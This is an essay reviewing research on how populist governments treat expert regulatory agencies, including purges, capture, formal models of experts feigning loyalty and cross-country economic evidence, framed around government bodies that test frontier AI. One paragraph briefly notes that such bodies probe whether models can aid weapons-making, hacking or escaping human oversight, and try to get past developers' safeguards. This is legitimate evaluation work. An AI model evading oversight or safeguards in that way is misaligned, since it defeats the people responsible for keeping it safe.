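# How Populist Governments Treat Expert Regulatory Agencies, and What This Means for Agencies That Test Frontier AI

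## Populism, expert agencies and what autonomy means

Modern governments leave many technical decisions to specialist agencies. These agencies approve medicines, supervise banks, set the prices that electricity networks may charge, measure unemployment and, since 2023, test advanced AI models. Nobody elects them, so their authority rests on knowledge. Populist politicians claim to speak for the people directly, and in office they often clash with such agencies by dismissing staff, appointing loyalists, cutting budgets, taking powers back or ignoring their advice. Governments of every kind sometimes do some of these things, and researchers want to know how far populists do them differently, and with what results. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines populism and an agency's independence, and scholars disagree about both.

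### Who counts as a populist

The most common definition treats populism as a set of ideas that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. The political scientists Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser call it a "thin" ideology because it leaves most other questions open. In *Populists, Democratic Backsliding, and Public Administration*, Bauer, Peters and colleagues adopt this definition and add the theorist Jan-Werner Müller's point that a leader who claims to speak for a single, morally unified people has no place for legitimate opponents. Populism is therefore hostile to pluralism as well as to elites.

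Populism is a thin ideology, so it fits very different programmes. The Loop's *There are no independent regulators under populist rule* contrasts three leaders: Javier Milei set out to dismantle Argentina's bureaucracy, Viktor Orbán centralised Hungary's state in the name of the national interest, and Andrej Babiš promised Czechs a government of technocrats.

Kurt Weyland, a scholar of Latin American politics, instead defines populism as a strategy for winning and holding power, in which a personal leader draws direct support from a large and mostly unorganised following, without a strong party in between. This definition depends less on what the leader believes than on how the leader rules. The two definitions cover many of the same people, but under the first a populist would quarrel with an expert agency as part of the elite, and under the second because it constrains a leader who needs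 freedom to act.

Counting populist governments requires a rule for deciding which ones fit a definition. Some researchers score speeches. The Global Populism Database uses trained readers to grade national leaders' speeches, and *Do Not Drain The Swamp! Populism, Bureaucracy and Economic Performance* (Morelli, Petrukhin and Vannoni, 2026) uses a language model to score the annual addresses of American state governors. Scoring speeches suits the first definition better than the second, because a leader can rule personally while talking mildly. Other researchers rely on scholarly consensus. The economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch used the academic literature to compile their list of populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. If scholars call a leader populist partly because he attacked courts and agencies, using such a list to show that populists attack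 agencies is partly circular.

The disputed cases of populism include prominent leaders and governments, so a statistical result that depends on them deserves some suspicion. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both campaigned against the state in terms close to those of today's right-wing populists, yet Bauer and Becker (2020), in *Populistische Verwaltungspolitik*, leave both out because, they argue, both respected the basic rules of political competition. The same article includes Christoph Blocher, who was one minister in Switzerland's seven-member coalition government and never led it. Paola Coletti's paper on Italian regulators, in *Democratic backsliding and public administration* (2026), covers the governments of both Giuseppe Conte and Giorgia Meloni, although Conte's second cabinet was a coalition with the centre-left.

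### Why governments gave power away

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes independent regulators as highly specialised bodies that hold considerable public authority outside the direct control of elected politicians. Such bodies were once found mainly in the United States, or only in fields such as financial markets, but from the 1990s they spread to most rich countries and many policy areas.

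One reason governments delegate is expertise. A minister cannot personally judge a drug trial or a bank's balance sheet, but a specialised body can recruit and keep people who can. The other reason is credible commitment, a promise that others believe because whoever made it cannot easily break it.

Suppose a government wants a private firm to build an electricity network, which will cost 100 million to build and 5 million a year to run. The government promises prices that will bring in 15 million a year, so the firm would recover its investment in ten years. Once the cables are in the ground, the firm cannot dig them up and sell them, so it will keep operating as long as its revenue exceeds 5 million a year. Before the next election, the government is therefore tempted to cut prices until the firm's revenue is only 6 million a year. Households would pay less and still have electricity, but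 the firm would need a century to recover its investment. A sensible investor foresees this and either refuses to build or demands much higher prices at the outset.

Economists call this the hold-up problem, and AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* presents it as the main economic reason for independence. Good intentions do not solve it, because even an honest government cannot bind its successor. A regulator who serves a fixed term, sets prices by published rules and does not face voters partly solves it.

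The evidence supports this account only in part. Gilardi found that utility regulators in Western Europe had more legal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines or the environment, as one would expect if governments were trying to reassure investors. But governments also created independent agencies in fields where few investors needed reassurance. Gilardi and Maggetti attribute much of the spread to imitation, with each new agency making the next easier to justify until independence became the default. They add that politicians who expect to lose office may delegate to keep their opponents from changing policy later. Newly elected governments are therefore sometimes right when they complain that their predecessors' preferences have been locked in.

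Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025) argue in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State* that independent regulators never built the broad public support that courts and central banks enjoy, and that few have a visible constituency that would defend them.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the independence the law gives an agency. Researchers measure it by reading statutes to find out how long the agency's head serves, who appoints the head and who can dismiss them, whether a minister can overturn the agency's decisions, where its money comes from, and whether it controls its own staffing. Actual independence is the extent to which officials make daily decisions without outside direction. Its indicators include how often officials meet politicians, whether appointments follow party lines, and how much influence the government has over the agency's budget.

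The measured link between an agency's legal protections and its freedom in practice is weak. An agency with few legal protections may have great freedom because ministers respect its work or have no interest in it, while a well-protected one may follow every hint from the prime minister's office.

Formal independence can also change quickly. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held that Congress may not bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that lower courts had at first applied broadly to multimember boards. Protection from dismissal is only one part of independence, as AEI points out, but it is the part American law had relied on most visibly.

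An AI testing body has little formal independence to lose. It is a government unit that evaluates what frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can do and what harm they might cause. Its staff get access to a model, often before release and usually because the developer agrees. They test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human oversight, and they try to get past the developer's safeguards. They report the results to the developer and other parts of government, and they publish some of their methods and findings. The best-known examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in 2025 and took its present name in 2026. Both bodies sit inside ministries.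 They are expert agencies but not legally independent regulators, and they mainly produce measurements rather than binding rules.

An agency may also need independence from both politicians and industry. Political capture means that the governing party controls an agency for its own ends, and industry capture means that the regulated firms do. The two seem able to occur together when a government has allies in business, although Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that one tends to exclude the other because an agency cannot serve both. Yesilkagit and colleagues cite Jair Bolsonaro's coalition with agribusiness in Brazil, which loosened environmental rules in the Amazon, and research finding that rulers in Hungary, Turkey and Malaysia reshaped regulators to favour friendly firms. In such cases the government and the firms want the same thing, but the firms may have to give something back, because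 governments that hand out favours expect jobs, investment and political support.

### The moves open to a government

A government that wants more control over an agency can interfere with its staff, funding, advice or legal powers. The bluntest option is a purge, the removal of many officials in a short time for political reasons. In his first years as president of Peru, from 1990, Alberto Fujimori carried out mass dismissals. He later hired again but gave the new staff fewer privileges.

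Appointing loyalists is slower and usually lawful, because most constitutions let the government fill senior posts. *The Unexpected Actor* combines military and civil service records to trace how officers moved into Brazil's regulatory agencies under Bolsonaro. Leaving a post empty can also work. Bauer and Becker note that Donald Trump did this in his first term, and that the leaderless agencies often functioned somewhat less well as a result.

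Cutting an agency's budget and staff leaves its powers intact but takes away the means to use them. Bauer and colleagues mention a variant that is harder to see from outside, in which a government overloads a unit with administrative demands or withholds information from it. A leader can go further and bypass the agency, leaving its staff and budget in place but taking advice from a parallel staff, outside experts or friends. Neglect can backfire, however, because officials whom nobody directs keep applying the existing law, perhaps with more freedom than before.

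De-delegation means taking powers back by changing the law. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) counts abolishing a body, reducing its powers and adding new legal controls as de-delegation, but not using controls that politicians already have, such as appointments and budgets. The project covered regulators, central banks, courts and international organisations, chosen because they had faced strong political attack. Even in these cases, lasting formal reversal was uncommon, and politicians often widened the bodies' powers. Politicians have less reason to change the law when existing controls are enough. A researcher who counts only changes in statutes will therefore miss much of how politicians control these bodies, although Yesilkagit and colleagues caution that the project did not look specifically at populist rule.

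Finally, in conversion, a government keeps the agency but changes its purpose. According to Yesilkagit and colleagues, governments in Hungary and Turkey did this by turning regulators towards nationalist economic policy. Conversion is probably the hardest move to detect, because the agency's name, staff numbers and budget may all stay the same.

Bauer and colleagues sort the available tools under five headings: structure, resources, personnel, norms and accountability. Norms cover the pressure on officials to treat criticism as disloyalty, and accountability covers what parliament, the press and the public are allowed to find out. They drew the list from how fascist governments in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Austria remade their bureaucracies. They state explicitly in the book that today's populists are not fascists, but a checklist based on democracies that collapsed may still bias its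 users towards seeing the early stages of collapse.

Bauer and Becker concede that ordinary handbooks of administrative reform include the same tools. They see the difference in how deep the changes go and whether a successor can undo them. It is normal for a new government to replace the political officials at the top of its ministries, since the next one can do the same. It crosses a line when it also tries to prevent its successors from doing so. This test is reasonable but hard to apply in a government's first year, when nobody yet knows which changes will prove reversible.

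### Capture, dismantling, sabotage or reform

A populist government's choice of moves should depend on what it wants and what it is able to do. In *Democratic backsliding, populism, and public administration*, Bauer and Becker (2020) distinguish four strategies and illustrate each with one leader. Their German article of the same year derives the four from two conditions: whether the populists see the state as useful or as an enemy, and whether the administration they inherit is fragile or robust.

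| | Fragile administration | Robust administration |
|---|---|---|
| **State seen as useful** | Capture (Orbán, Hungary) | Reform (Blocher, Switzerland) |
| **State seen as an enemy** | Dismantling (Fujimori, Peru) | Sabotage (Trump's first term, United States) |

Orbán wanted a strong state to protect a Christian-national culture. Two decades of halting reform had left Hungary's civil service weak, so he could take it over. Fujimori blamed a self-serving establishment for Peru's economic crisis, and the country's administration, party system and civil society were too weak to resist him. He abolished regional institutions, moved much of the budget into a new ministry of the presidency and disabled regulators that might have obstructed privatisation.

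Blocher shared the populist contempt for the establishment, but his party wanted more state action on security, infrastructure and social insurance. Coalition government, federalism and direct democracy limited what he could do. He trimmed the staff of his own justice and police department and admitted that the results were marginal. Trump attacked the administrative state itself, but Congress refused his deep cuts to the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department. He then relied on measures he could take alone, such as appointing known critics of agencies to lead them.

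The scheme is useful mainly because it separates motive from opportunity, but it is not yet a tested theory. Bauer and Becker picked the four cases as typical examples, so the cases illustrate the scheme but cannot confirm it. They also name other factors that should matter, including the size of the parliamentary majority and the reaction of officials. Anyone applying the scheme risks judging robustness by the outcome and counting any administration that held out as robust. Robustness can also erode. In 2026 the Supreme Court largely removed the legal protection that American commissioners had during Trump's first term. Finally, the scheme classifies whole governments, while a leader may capture one agency, underfund a second and ignore a third.

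### What researchers have mostly studied

Yesilkagit and colleagues reviewed this scholarship and found much work on the civil service, central government departments and frontline staff who deal with citizens, but little on independent regulators. Bauer (2024), in *Public Administration Under Populist Rule*, argues that the field needs more comparison between countries.

The gap matters because regulators are in a different position from ministries. A ministry official answers to a superior and ultimately to a minister, while the head of a regulator has legal protection against such orders and often has allies among foreign regulators. But Yesilkagit and colleagues argue that regulators work in the open and cannot quietly stall as a ministry official might, so they depend heavily on their reputation, which a hostile leader will attack. It is unclear whether regulators are safer overall,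 and findings about ministries cannot settle the question. Researchers have begun to study regulators directly. In *From agents of the people to agents of authority*, Dobbins and Labanino (2025) examine how illiberal populism affects the dealings between regulators and outside groups in four post-communist countries. Neither literature fully fits AI testing bodies, which have the specialised staff and foreign partners of a regulator but the legal position of a ministry office.

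## Theories of why populists replace experts, and the democratic case for control

Replacing a competent official with a less competent one seems to go against a leader's own interests, because the government's results will probably get worse. Economists have two main explanations for why leaders do it. One is that the leader wants a particular policy whatever the facts are, and officials who know the facts are harder to persuade. The other is that voters distrust the experts and will accept worse services to get rid of them. Both explanations are mathematical models, so they can show that replacing experts makes sense under certain assumptions, but not that any real government did it for those reasons.

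### Why a populist may prefer officials who know less

In *Bureaucrats under populism*, Sasso and Morelli (2021) treat a populist as a politician who has committed to one policy and wants it carried out in all circumstances. An earlier working paper with the same title (Morelli and Sasso, 2020) contains the full mathematics.

The model has two periods with an election in between. Each period has one politician and one official, and the official sets policy at a number between 0 and 1. The number could be a tariff, where 0 is free trade and 1 is a total ban on imports. The right policy depends on circumstances and is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. A populist politician always wants 1, while a non-populist wants the right policy. Officials also want the right policy, and they lose the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the right one, even after they have left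 office. They also value holding their post at R per period.

Some officials are experts, who know the right policy before they act. The others do not, but they have the same preferences. The politician cannot tell which kind he has. After the official sets policy, everyone learns what the right policy was, and the politician keeps or dismisses her. An election follows, and the winner can look at the official's record and dismiss her before she acts again. Any replacement comes at random from a pool with a known share of non-experts.

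A populist keeps only officials who choose 1. A non-expert left to herself would guess 1/2, for an average loss of 1/12. Choosing 1 raises her average loss to 1/3, so she will obey if the post is worth at least the difference, 1/4. An expert knows the right policy. If it is 1/3, choosing 1 gives her a loss of (2/3)², or 4/9, which a post worth 1/4 does not offset, so in the last period she refuses. The populist therefore prefers non-experts, even though they agree with him no more than experts do.

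In the first period the expert has more reason to comply, because she would keep her post and could prevent a worse decision later. This is feigned loyalty: she carries out a policy she thinks wrong in order to stay. Suppose that a populist is in office, the right policy is 1/3, the post is worth 1/4, a populist has an even chance of winning the election, and half of the possible replacements are non-experts. The paper's payoffs then give these values for the expert:

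| | She gives the populist his policy | She implements the right policy and loses her post |
|---|---|---|
| This period | 0.250 − 0.444 = −0.194 | 0 |
| Next period, if a populist wins | 0.083 | −0.188 |
| Next period, if a non-populist wins | 0.250 | −0.042 |
| Expected total | −0.028 | −0.115 |

She feigns loyalty because −0.028 is better than −0.115. Most of the difference comes from the −0.188, which reflects the risk that a non-expert will hold her post under another populist and choose 1 regardless of the facts. If every possible replacement were an expert, the total in the right-hand column would be only −0.021, and she would implement the right policy. Feigning becomes more common as the pool of replacements gets worse.

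The prospect of a populist government affects experts most clearly while a non-populist is in office. An expert can then do the right thing and keep her post for now, but this reveals her expertise, and a populist who wins the election will dismiss her. She can hide her expertise by choosing 1/2, as a colleague who knew nothing would. With the same numbers as before, she starts to do this once the chance of a populist victory passes about 10 per cent. Populists out of office can therefore damage the advice that governments get, whether they have yet to win an election or have lost one.

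The published abstract states that feigning is more common when future populist leadership is likelier. But the working paper finds that when a populist already holds office, this is true only if the pool of possible replacements is weak enough. For a post worth 1/4, more than 60 per cent of the pool must be non-experts. If the pool is stronger, experts feign more when a return to normal government is likely, because they expect a non-populist to reward honest work and try to keep their posts until then.

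The theory predicts that turnover will be higher under populists than under non-populists where the bureaucracy is strong, and lower where it is weak. This is because populists dismiss officials who have shown themselves to be experts, while non-populists dismiss those who have shown that they are not. Suppose a post is worth 1/4 and the next politician has an even chance of being a populist. If 10 per cent of the bureaucracy are non-experts, the official leaves 29 per cent of the time under a populist and 4 per cent under a non-populist. If 90 per cent are non-experts, the figures are 2 and 11 per cent. Low turnover under a populist may therefore mean only that there were few experts to dismiss. *A Costly Commitment* (2023) found more forced departures of top officials under populist mayors in Italian municipalities, which fits the first half of the prediction.

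Morelli and Sasso also warn that a researcher who studies only a populist's first years will overestimate how far he controls the bureaucracy, because an expert who feigns loyalty looks exactly like a non-expert. A higher salary may attract better candidates, but it also makes them easier for a populist to buy. Cutting training and screening serves a populist just as well as raising pay and fits better with attacks on the elite, so the model predicts that populists who expect to stay in power will let expertise decline. Experts who care more about policy than about their posts resist more often, and populists dismiss more of them.

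The model leaves out officials' legal protection against dismissal and experts' own political views, both of which matter a good deal in practice. In the model, an expert who defies the government is always right about the policy. Populists and many other people would dispute this.

### Why voters may want to drain the swamp

Populist leaders often promise to "drain the swamp", meaning to replace entrenched officials with outsiders. Gratton and Lee (2025), in *Drain the Swamp*, ask why voters would want this if the outsiders do the job worse. In their model, which does not require voters to be ignorant, voters and officials would agree on every decision if they knew all the facts, but they weigh mistakes differently.

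In Gratton and Lee's model, an emergency may or may not happen in each period. Experienced officials provide better public services than novices, and they also receive an imperfect signal of whether there is an emergency. They can then launch a costly emergency policy. Voters want them to do so only when they have detected a threat, which the paper calls the officials' mandate. But officials are "hawkish", meaning that a false alarm hurts them less than it hurts voters. The paper's example is climate policy. Officials and academics have secure jobs, so they lose less than other people if the government restricts economic activity to prevent a danger that turns out not to exist.

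Voters cannot see the signal, but with some probability the press or a parliamentary inquiry reveals it. Voters can stop an emergency policy only by replacing the officials with novices. Novices provide poorer services and never launch emergency policies, but they become experienced after one period.

Gratton and Lee illustrate the model with an example in which emergencies occur in 40 per cent of periods, voters have a 35 per cent chance of learning what officials knew, and officials consider a false alarm a twentieth as bad as a missed emergency. Suppose also that the officials' signal about whether there is an emergency is right 70 per cent of the time. When they detect nothing, there is still a 22 per cent chance of an emergency. Voters consider both mistakes equally bad, so they would do nothing, but the officials would prefer to act. If the signal were right more than 93 per cent of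 the time, the officials would also prefer to do nothing. The disagreement therefore comes from the officials' limited competence combined with their hawkishness.

What happens next depends on how much voters value the better services. The table gives that value on a scale where getting the emergency decision right is worth 1.

| Service advantage of experienced officials | What officials do | What voters do |
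|---|---|---|
| Above 0.56 (technocracy) | Always launch the emergency policy | Never replace them, because it would cost too much |
| 0.20 to 0.56 (informed populism) | Always launch it | Replace them when they learn that the alarm was unfounded |
| Below 0.20 (pre-emptive populism) | Sometimes launch it without having detected a threat | Also replace them sometimes without knowing |

In a better outcome, which the paper calls responsive democracy, officials keep to their mandate because they fear exposure, so voters never have to carry out the threat. For this to happen in this example, the signal must be right at least 86 per cent of the time, and the officials must not be so useful that voters would never be willing to lose them.

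The populist outcomes produce cycles. Voters remove the experienced officials, services get worse and nobody responds to emergencies. The novices who replace them gain experience, then face the same temptation and suspicion. In pre-emptive populism, with a service advantage of 0.1, voters who cannot see the signal replace the officials about half the time after an alarm, and nearly three-fifths of the officials they remove had detected a threat and done what voters wanted. The voters are making a reasonable decision with the information they have, though an outsider who knew the facts would think they were acting against their own interests.

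A working democracy can fall into these cycles if officials become less competent or more hawkish, if emergencies become more frequent, or if voters find it harder to learn what officials knew. Gratton and Lee think the financial crisis of 2007–2009 caused several of these changes at once in the United States. They also found, in European survey data from 2017 to 2022, that people with less confidence in the civil service were more likely to support anti-elite parties. The link shrank by about half once they accounted for confidence in parties and parliament, so some of it probably reflects a general distrust of politics. The data also cannot show whether low confidence in the civil service came before support for these parties or after it.

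### Which reforms would reduce the cycles

Recruitment is the most promising area for reform in this model. Officials who share ordinary voters' economic risks are less hawkish, and reducing hawkishness is the only change that never makes purges more frequent. Gratton and Lee suggest recruiting from a wider range of social backgrounds and narrowing the gap in job security between public and private employment. They acknowledge that more representative officials might be less competent.

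Hiring cleverer officials restores responsive democracy if the improvement is large enough, but a small improvement can increase purges. In informed populism, officials raise the alarm whatever they see. Most periods are calm, so cleverer officials, who judge threats more accurately, detect fewer of them, and voters catch these officials raising more unfounded alarms. More transparency also increases purges in informed populism, though it reduces them in pre-emptive populism. The paper measures how often voters purge officials. Fewer purges do not always leave voters better off, so these results do not imply that governments should hire worse officials or hide information.

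Protecting officials from dismissal, the usual remedy, works badly if a country adopts it while officials are still keeping to their mandate. In an example where officials' signals are right 90 per cent of the time and fear of dismissal keeps them to their mandate, legal protections that block about 46 per cent of attempted dismissals are enough to change this. Officials begin to launch emergency policies without having detected a threat, and voters begin trying to remove them. In a country already in pre-emptive populism, some extra protection increases both attempted and successful purges. Very strong protection reduces successful purges, but officials then ignore their mandate and voters keep trying and failing to remove them.

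This result depends on two assumptions that favour dismissal. The first is that voters can discipline officials only by having them dismissed, and not by reprimands, appeals to a court or a change in the law. The second is that protected officials use their freedom only to overreact, whereas real officials may also use it to report an unwelcome result. Morelli and Sasso's model suggests the opposite danger, that experts who are easy to dismiss will hide what they know. A law protecting officials could therefore make them more honest or less accountable, depending on whether voters or officials have more reason to distrust the government in power.

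### The democratic case for political control

The first reason for political control is that an election should be able to change what the government does. Suppose a party wins on a promise to change energy policy, but an agency makes the decisions, and the party's opponents have appointed the agency's board for years to come. The new government then can't make the change that voters elected it to make. In American law, a version of this argument supports the president's power to dismiss agency heads, but the argument does not depend on any particular constitution.

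The democratic case for control holds even if experts are honest and unbiased. Writing in ProMarket, Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer imagine 100 voters choosing between two policies. Policy A is worth 11 to each of 60 voters and nothing to the other 40, while policy B is worth 10 to everyone. A majority would vote for A, but an expert who added up everyone's welfare would choose B, which is worth 1,000 in total to A's 660. The majority could then correctly complain that the expert had overruled it. Defenders of the expert could reply that A gives each of the 60 only 1 more than B does, and each of the other 40 gets 10 less. Which side is right depends on whether policy should follow the number of people who want something or how much they want it, and expertise cannot settle that.

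Gratton and Edenhofer argue that when a majority delegates to experts because it expects to lose power, the arrangement lasts only if power changes hands often and the experts' decisions favour different groups at different times. If the same side keeps losing, it will try to take the powers back when it wins. *How nonmajoritarian institutions make silent majorities vocal* makes the related historical argument that central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations locked in liberal policies across most established democracies and so helped produce authoritarian populism.

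Mainstream parties react the same way when a rule keeps going against them. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* describes Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional rule from 2009 that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP. The Social Democrats helped introduce it. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted the rule strictly, which disrupted the budget of a coalition led by the Social Democrats, and centre-left parties pushed for reform. Wanting to take a decision back from an unelected body is therefore a poor test of whether a party is populist.

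Experts also have interests and blind spots. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found that Democrats are the largest political group among American federal civil servants and that their overrepresentation grows with seniority. They also followed individual procurement officers through changes of president, and found that cost overruns were 8 per cent above the average overrun when an officer's politics did not match the president's. A new president therefore has some reason to worry about officials from the other side. However, the evidence suggests that these officials are less motivated rather than deliberately resisting, and replacing everyone after each election would cause its own problems. The Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Implementing Schedule F* reviews research on a plan to make many senior American civil servants easier to dismiss.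 It concludes that officials use their discretion, but that it is unclear whether this systematically disadvantages presidents. It also links merit-based civil services to better performance and less corruption.

An agency insulated from politicians can still be influenced by industry. Regulated firms deal with their regulator regularly, while most voters never think about it, and an agency that ministers cannot overrule may be a more valuable target for lobbying. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) accounts for this by assuming that politicians and officials may each be either honest or serving special interests. Voters see which policy the government adopts but not whether it was right. An honest politician may therefore reject a sensible cut in corporate tax because voters would see it as a favour to business and vote him out. If officials have enough influence over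 policy, he loses the incentive to do this. But that influence also gives more power to officials who do serve business. Voters can therefore be best served when officials have a moderate amount of influence, enough to discourage politicians from pandering but not enough to let corrupt officials decide everything.

### Control of goals and control of findings

Defenders of expert agencies often reply that politicians should control an agency's goals but not its findings. Elected leaders decide how much risk, cost or inequality to accept, and experts report the facts and the likely effects of each choice. Many disputes over expertise are about goals. In a column for the Taipei Times (2023), the economist Diane Coyle observes that analysis cannot settle whether a state should subsidise its own high-technology firms or give foreign suppliers an equal chance, because the answer depends on uncertain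 judgements and on who wins and loses. Changing an agency's instructions on such a question is a proper role of government, but a government has no similar claim to decide how many people are unemployed or whether a drug works.

The line is harder to draw in practice because experts often combine a finding with a choice about risk. In Gratton and Lee's example, officials who detect no threat still believe there is a 22 per cent chance of an emergency. That estimate is a finding, but deciding whether it justifies an expensive response means choosing which mistake is worse. Officials who just announce an emergency make that choice on the public's behalf. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing its estimate and its uncertainty and letting elected leaders set the threshold for action. Leaders are then responsible for ignoring a risk, which may be why some prefer to leave the threshold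 to the experts.

The democratic case for control is weakest when control takes the form of loyalty tests. A leader who wants to lower unemployment needs to know whether it is falling, however partisan the programme. If officials keep their posts by giving the answer he wants, he can no longer tell a success from a disguised failure. In Morelli and Sasso's model, politicians learn nothing about an official's competence when experts feign loyalty, and the next government inherits the same uncertainty. This objection will not persuade a leader like the populist in the model, who wants one policy whatever the facts and loses nothing by being misinformed. The harm falls on the voters and the next government. But a leader who does not care whether a policy works cannot easily defend his control by appealing to the voters' interests.

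Officials can also present their own policy preferences as findings, and a government that suspects this needs some remedy short of dismissing them. UNSW BusinessThink suggests regular reviews of an agency's mandate and forms of oversight that stop short of total political control. These would let a new majority change the goals openly while the staff who measure the results stay in place. *The Undemocratic Dilemma*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that technocratic bodies have fed a deep distrust of the political system, but that abolishing them would probably make many citizens' lives worse. Adding more legal checks may not help much. Gratton and Edenhofer argue that strong checks can make it seem safer to vote for a leader with authoritarian leanings, since voters expect the institutions to limit the damage.

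## Comparisons across countries

If replacing experts makes government work worse, countries that populists have governed should show some of the damage. Economists have looked for it under many populists by studying national income, for which records go back more than a century. Political scientists have studied who runs many regulatory agencies and how long those people stay. But both groups have studied hardly any regulators under populist governments.

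### The economic cost of populist rule

In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) estimate that 15 years after a populist takes office, income per head is 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They classified 1,482 leaders of 60 countries since 1900 by searching 770 academic books, chapters and articles for each leader's name. They counted 51 as populists because these leaders made the struggle of the people against the elite the dominant theme of both their campaign and their time in office.

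Funke and colleagues did not use policies to classify leaders, which reduces the risk of circular reasoning but does not remove it. Two other lists use a similar definition, and their list agrees with these in 86 and 91 per cent of shared cases. Agreement falls to 68 and 61 per cent with two lists of Latin American leaders that also take economic policy into account. The main result holds when Funke and colleagues keep only the leaders who appear on at least one other list.

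In these comparisons, a government counts as populist only if a populist leads it. Austria's Freedom Party has twice been a junior coalition partner, so both governments count as non-populist. Because the non-populist group includes some governments with populist ministers, the measured difference between the two groups may be too small.

The main method is synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose income per head moved similarly before the populist took office. The mix might be half one neighbour, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third. If the country then falls behind the mix, the gap is the estimated effect. A gap of 10 per cent after 15 years means growth was about 0.7 percentage points a year slower. Simpler comparisons also show slower growth. A regression that adjusts for inflation, trade, institutions and financial crises gives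 a shortfall of 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year.

Many populists come to power after a recession or financial crisis, when growth might have been slow under anyone. Funke and colleagues therefore also built comparison countries with a similar history of crises and similar institutions. Conditions abroad also complicate the comparison. Magud et al. (2026) find that Latin America's most recent populist governments lasted longer than earlier ones because external conditions were unusually favourable. High export prices can fund policies that would otherwise fail sooner, so a populist's early results may owe more to world markets than to the government.

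The main estimate uses 28 episodes that began between 1946 and 2004, because the researchers wanted 15 years of data before and after each one began. Sixteen of the 28 were in Latin America, and three of those were separate presidencies of José María Velasco Ibarra in Ecuador. Viktor Orbán's government since 2010, Narendra Modi's in India and Donald Trump's first term began too late to be included, but a larger sample that includes them gives similar results.

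Some of the 28 episodes were also very short. Abdalá Bucaram governed Ecuador for six months, but the analysis still covers the country for 15 years. The 10 per cent is therefore the average loss in the years after a populist takes over, whoever governs later, and not the effect of 15 years of populist rule. Left-wing populists account for most of the loss, though income also fell behind under right-wing ones.

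### Whether an independent bureaucracy softens the loss

Morelli and colleagues ask whether the loss depends on the bureaucracy that a populist inherits. They use 28 core episodes from a database of 51 populist leaders, according to the Baffi Centre's *Morelli investigates the impact of burocracy on the costs of populism* (2026). Funke and colleagues' data has the same numbers, so the two studies probably share their cases. Morelli and colleagues add scores for the independence and capacity of each country's bureaucracy from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that asks specialists on each country to rate its institutions.

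Income fell less after a populist takeover where the bureaucracy was already strong, and particularly where it was more independent. The paper calls this evidence "suggestive", which is about right for 28 cases. Suppose that populist rule lowers income by 15 per cent where the bureaucracy is weak and by 5 per cent where it is strong, that 14 episodes fall into each group, and that chance typically moves the result of an episode by 15 percentage points either way. Even this large difference between the groups would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

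Countries with independent bureaucracies also differ from the rest in other ways. The 28 core episodes in Funke and colleagues' list include Japan under Junichiro Koizumi and Bolivia after its 1952 revolution. Japan had a stronger bureaucracy, but it was also richer and had more established courts and parties. Any of these differences might have limited the damage, and with so few cases, nobody can convincingly separate their effects.

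The scores also describe the bureaucracy before the populist took office, so they cannot show how long it keeps protecting the economy. They mostly cover ministries, and 13 of the 28 core episodes began before 1990, when few countries outside the United States had independent regulators. A finding that an independent civil service protects the economy is encouraging for regulators, but it is only indirect evidence about them.

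The same study therefore also compares American states, which have similar political systems, bureaucracies and economies. The data run from 1929 to 2023. Morelli and colleagues identified populist governors by having a language model grade 3,355 State of the State speeches, in which governors present their plans to the legislature. This approach, called holistic grading, gives a whole speech one mark for how populist it is instead of counting particular words. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) adapts the technique to language models.

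Income per head was significantly lower under populist governors in states without an independent civil service, but not in states that had one. Morelli and colleagues also followed income before and after populist governors took office, using a method that allows the effect to differ between states. Income fell after the governors took office, and the decline was concentrated in states that had not reformed their civil service. This timing makes it less likely that the link between populist governors and lower income arose simply because voters in declining states turned to populists.

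This is better evidence than the comparison between countries, because the states share a currency, a national government and a constitution. But a governor cannot set tariffs or print money, so the result is a poor guide to how much harm a president could do. The grades may also miss some populists, since a governor who attacks the elite at rallies may speak mildly to the legislature.

In the state results, civil service protection did more than cancel the loss, which implies that income in protected states was, if anything, higher under populist governors. This is harder to explain, because protection against a loss cannot by itself produce a gain. Protected officials may have carried out the useful parts of a populist's programme and held up the rest. States with a reformed civil service may also have had other advantages, such as cleaner elections or better schools, that account for some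 of the effect attributed to the civil service.

### Whether populists weaken the institutions they inherit

An independent bureaucracy protects a country only while it survives. Funke and colleagues report that checks and balances, judicial independence and press freedom tend to decline under populists. Cole and Schofer (2022) go further and conclude that populists often destroy democracy in the name of the people. Neither result is specifically about expert agencies, but courts and a free press help protect agencies from illegal interference.

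A more relevant study, from Rutgers University's public administration school (Rutgers SPAA, 2026), found that merit-based hiring and impartial decision-making decline as democracy weakens. The largest drop comes when mild erosion deepens, before democracy has collapsed. If that is right, a country may lose much of this protection while its elections are still competitive. However, the study measures democratic decline, not populism. Some populists leave democracy mostly intact, and many leaders who damage it are not populists.

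Studies of this kind often depend on expert ratings, which can be too low or too high. A specialist who hears a president threaten to purge the civil service may lower the civil service's score before anyone has lost a job. But if a government quietly fills an agency with allies and leaves its staff numbers and budget alone, specialists may not notice for years. The same people may also rate the state of democracy and the quality of the civil service. Their general opinion of a government can then affect both scores, so that democracy and the civil service appear to change together even if only one has changed.

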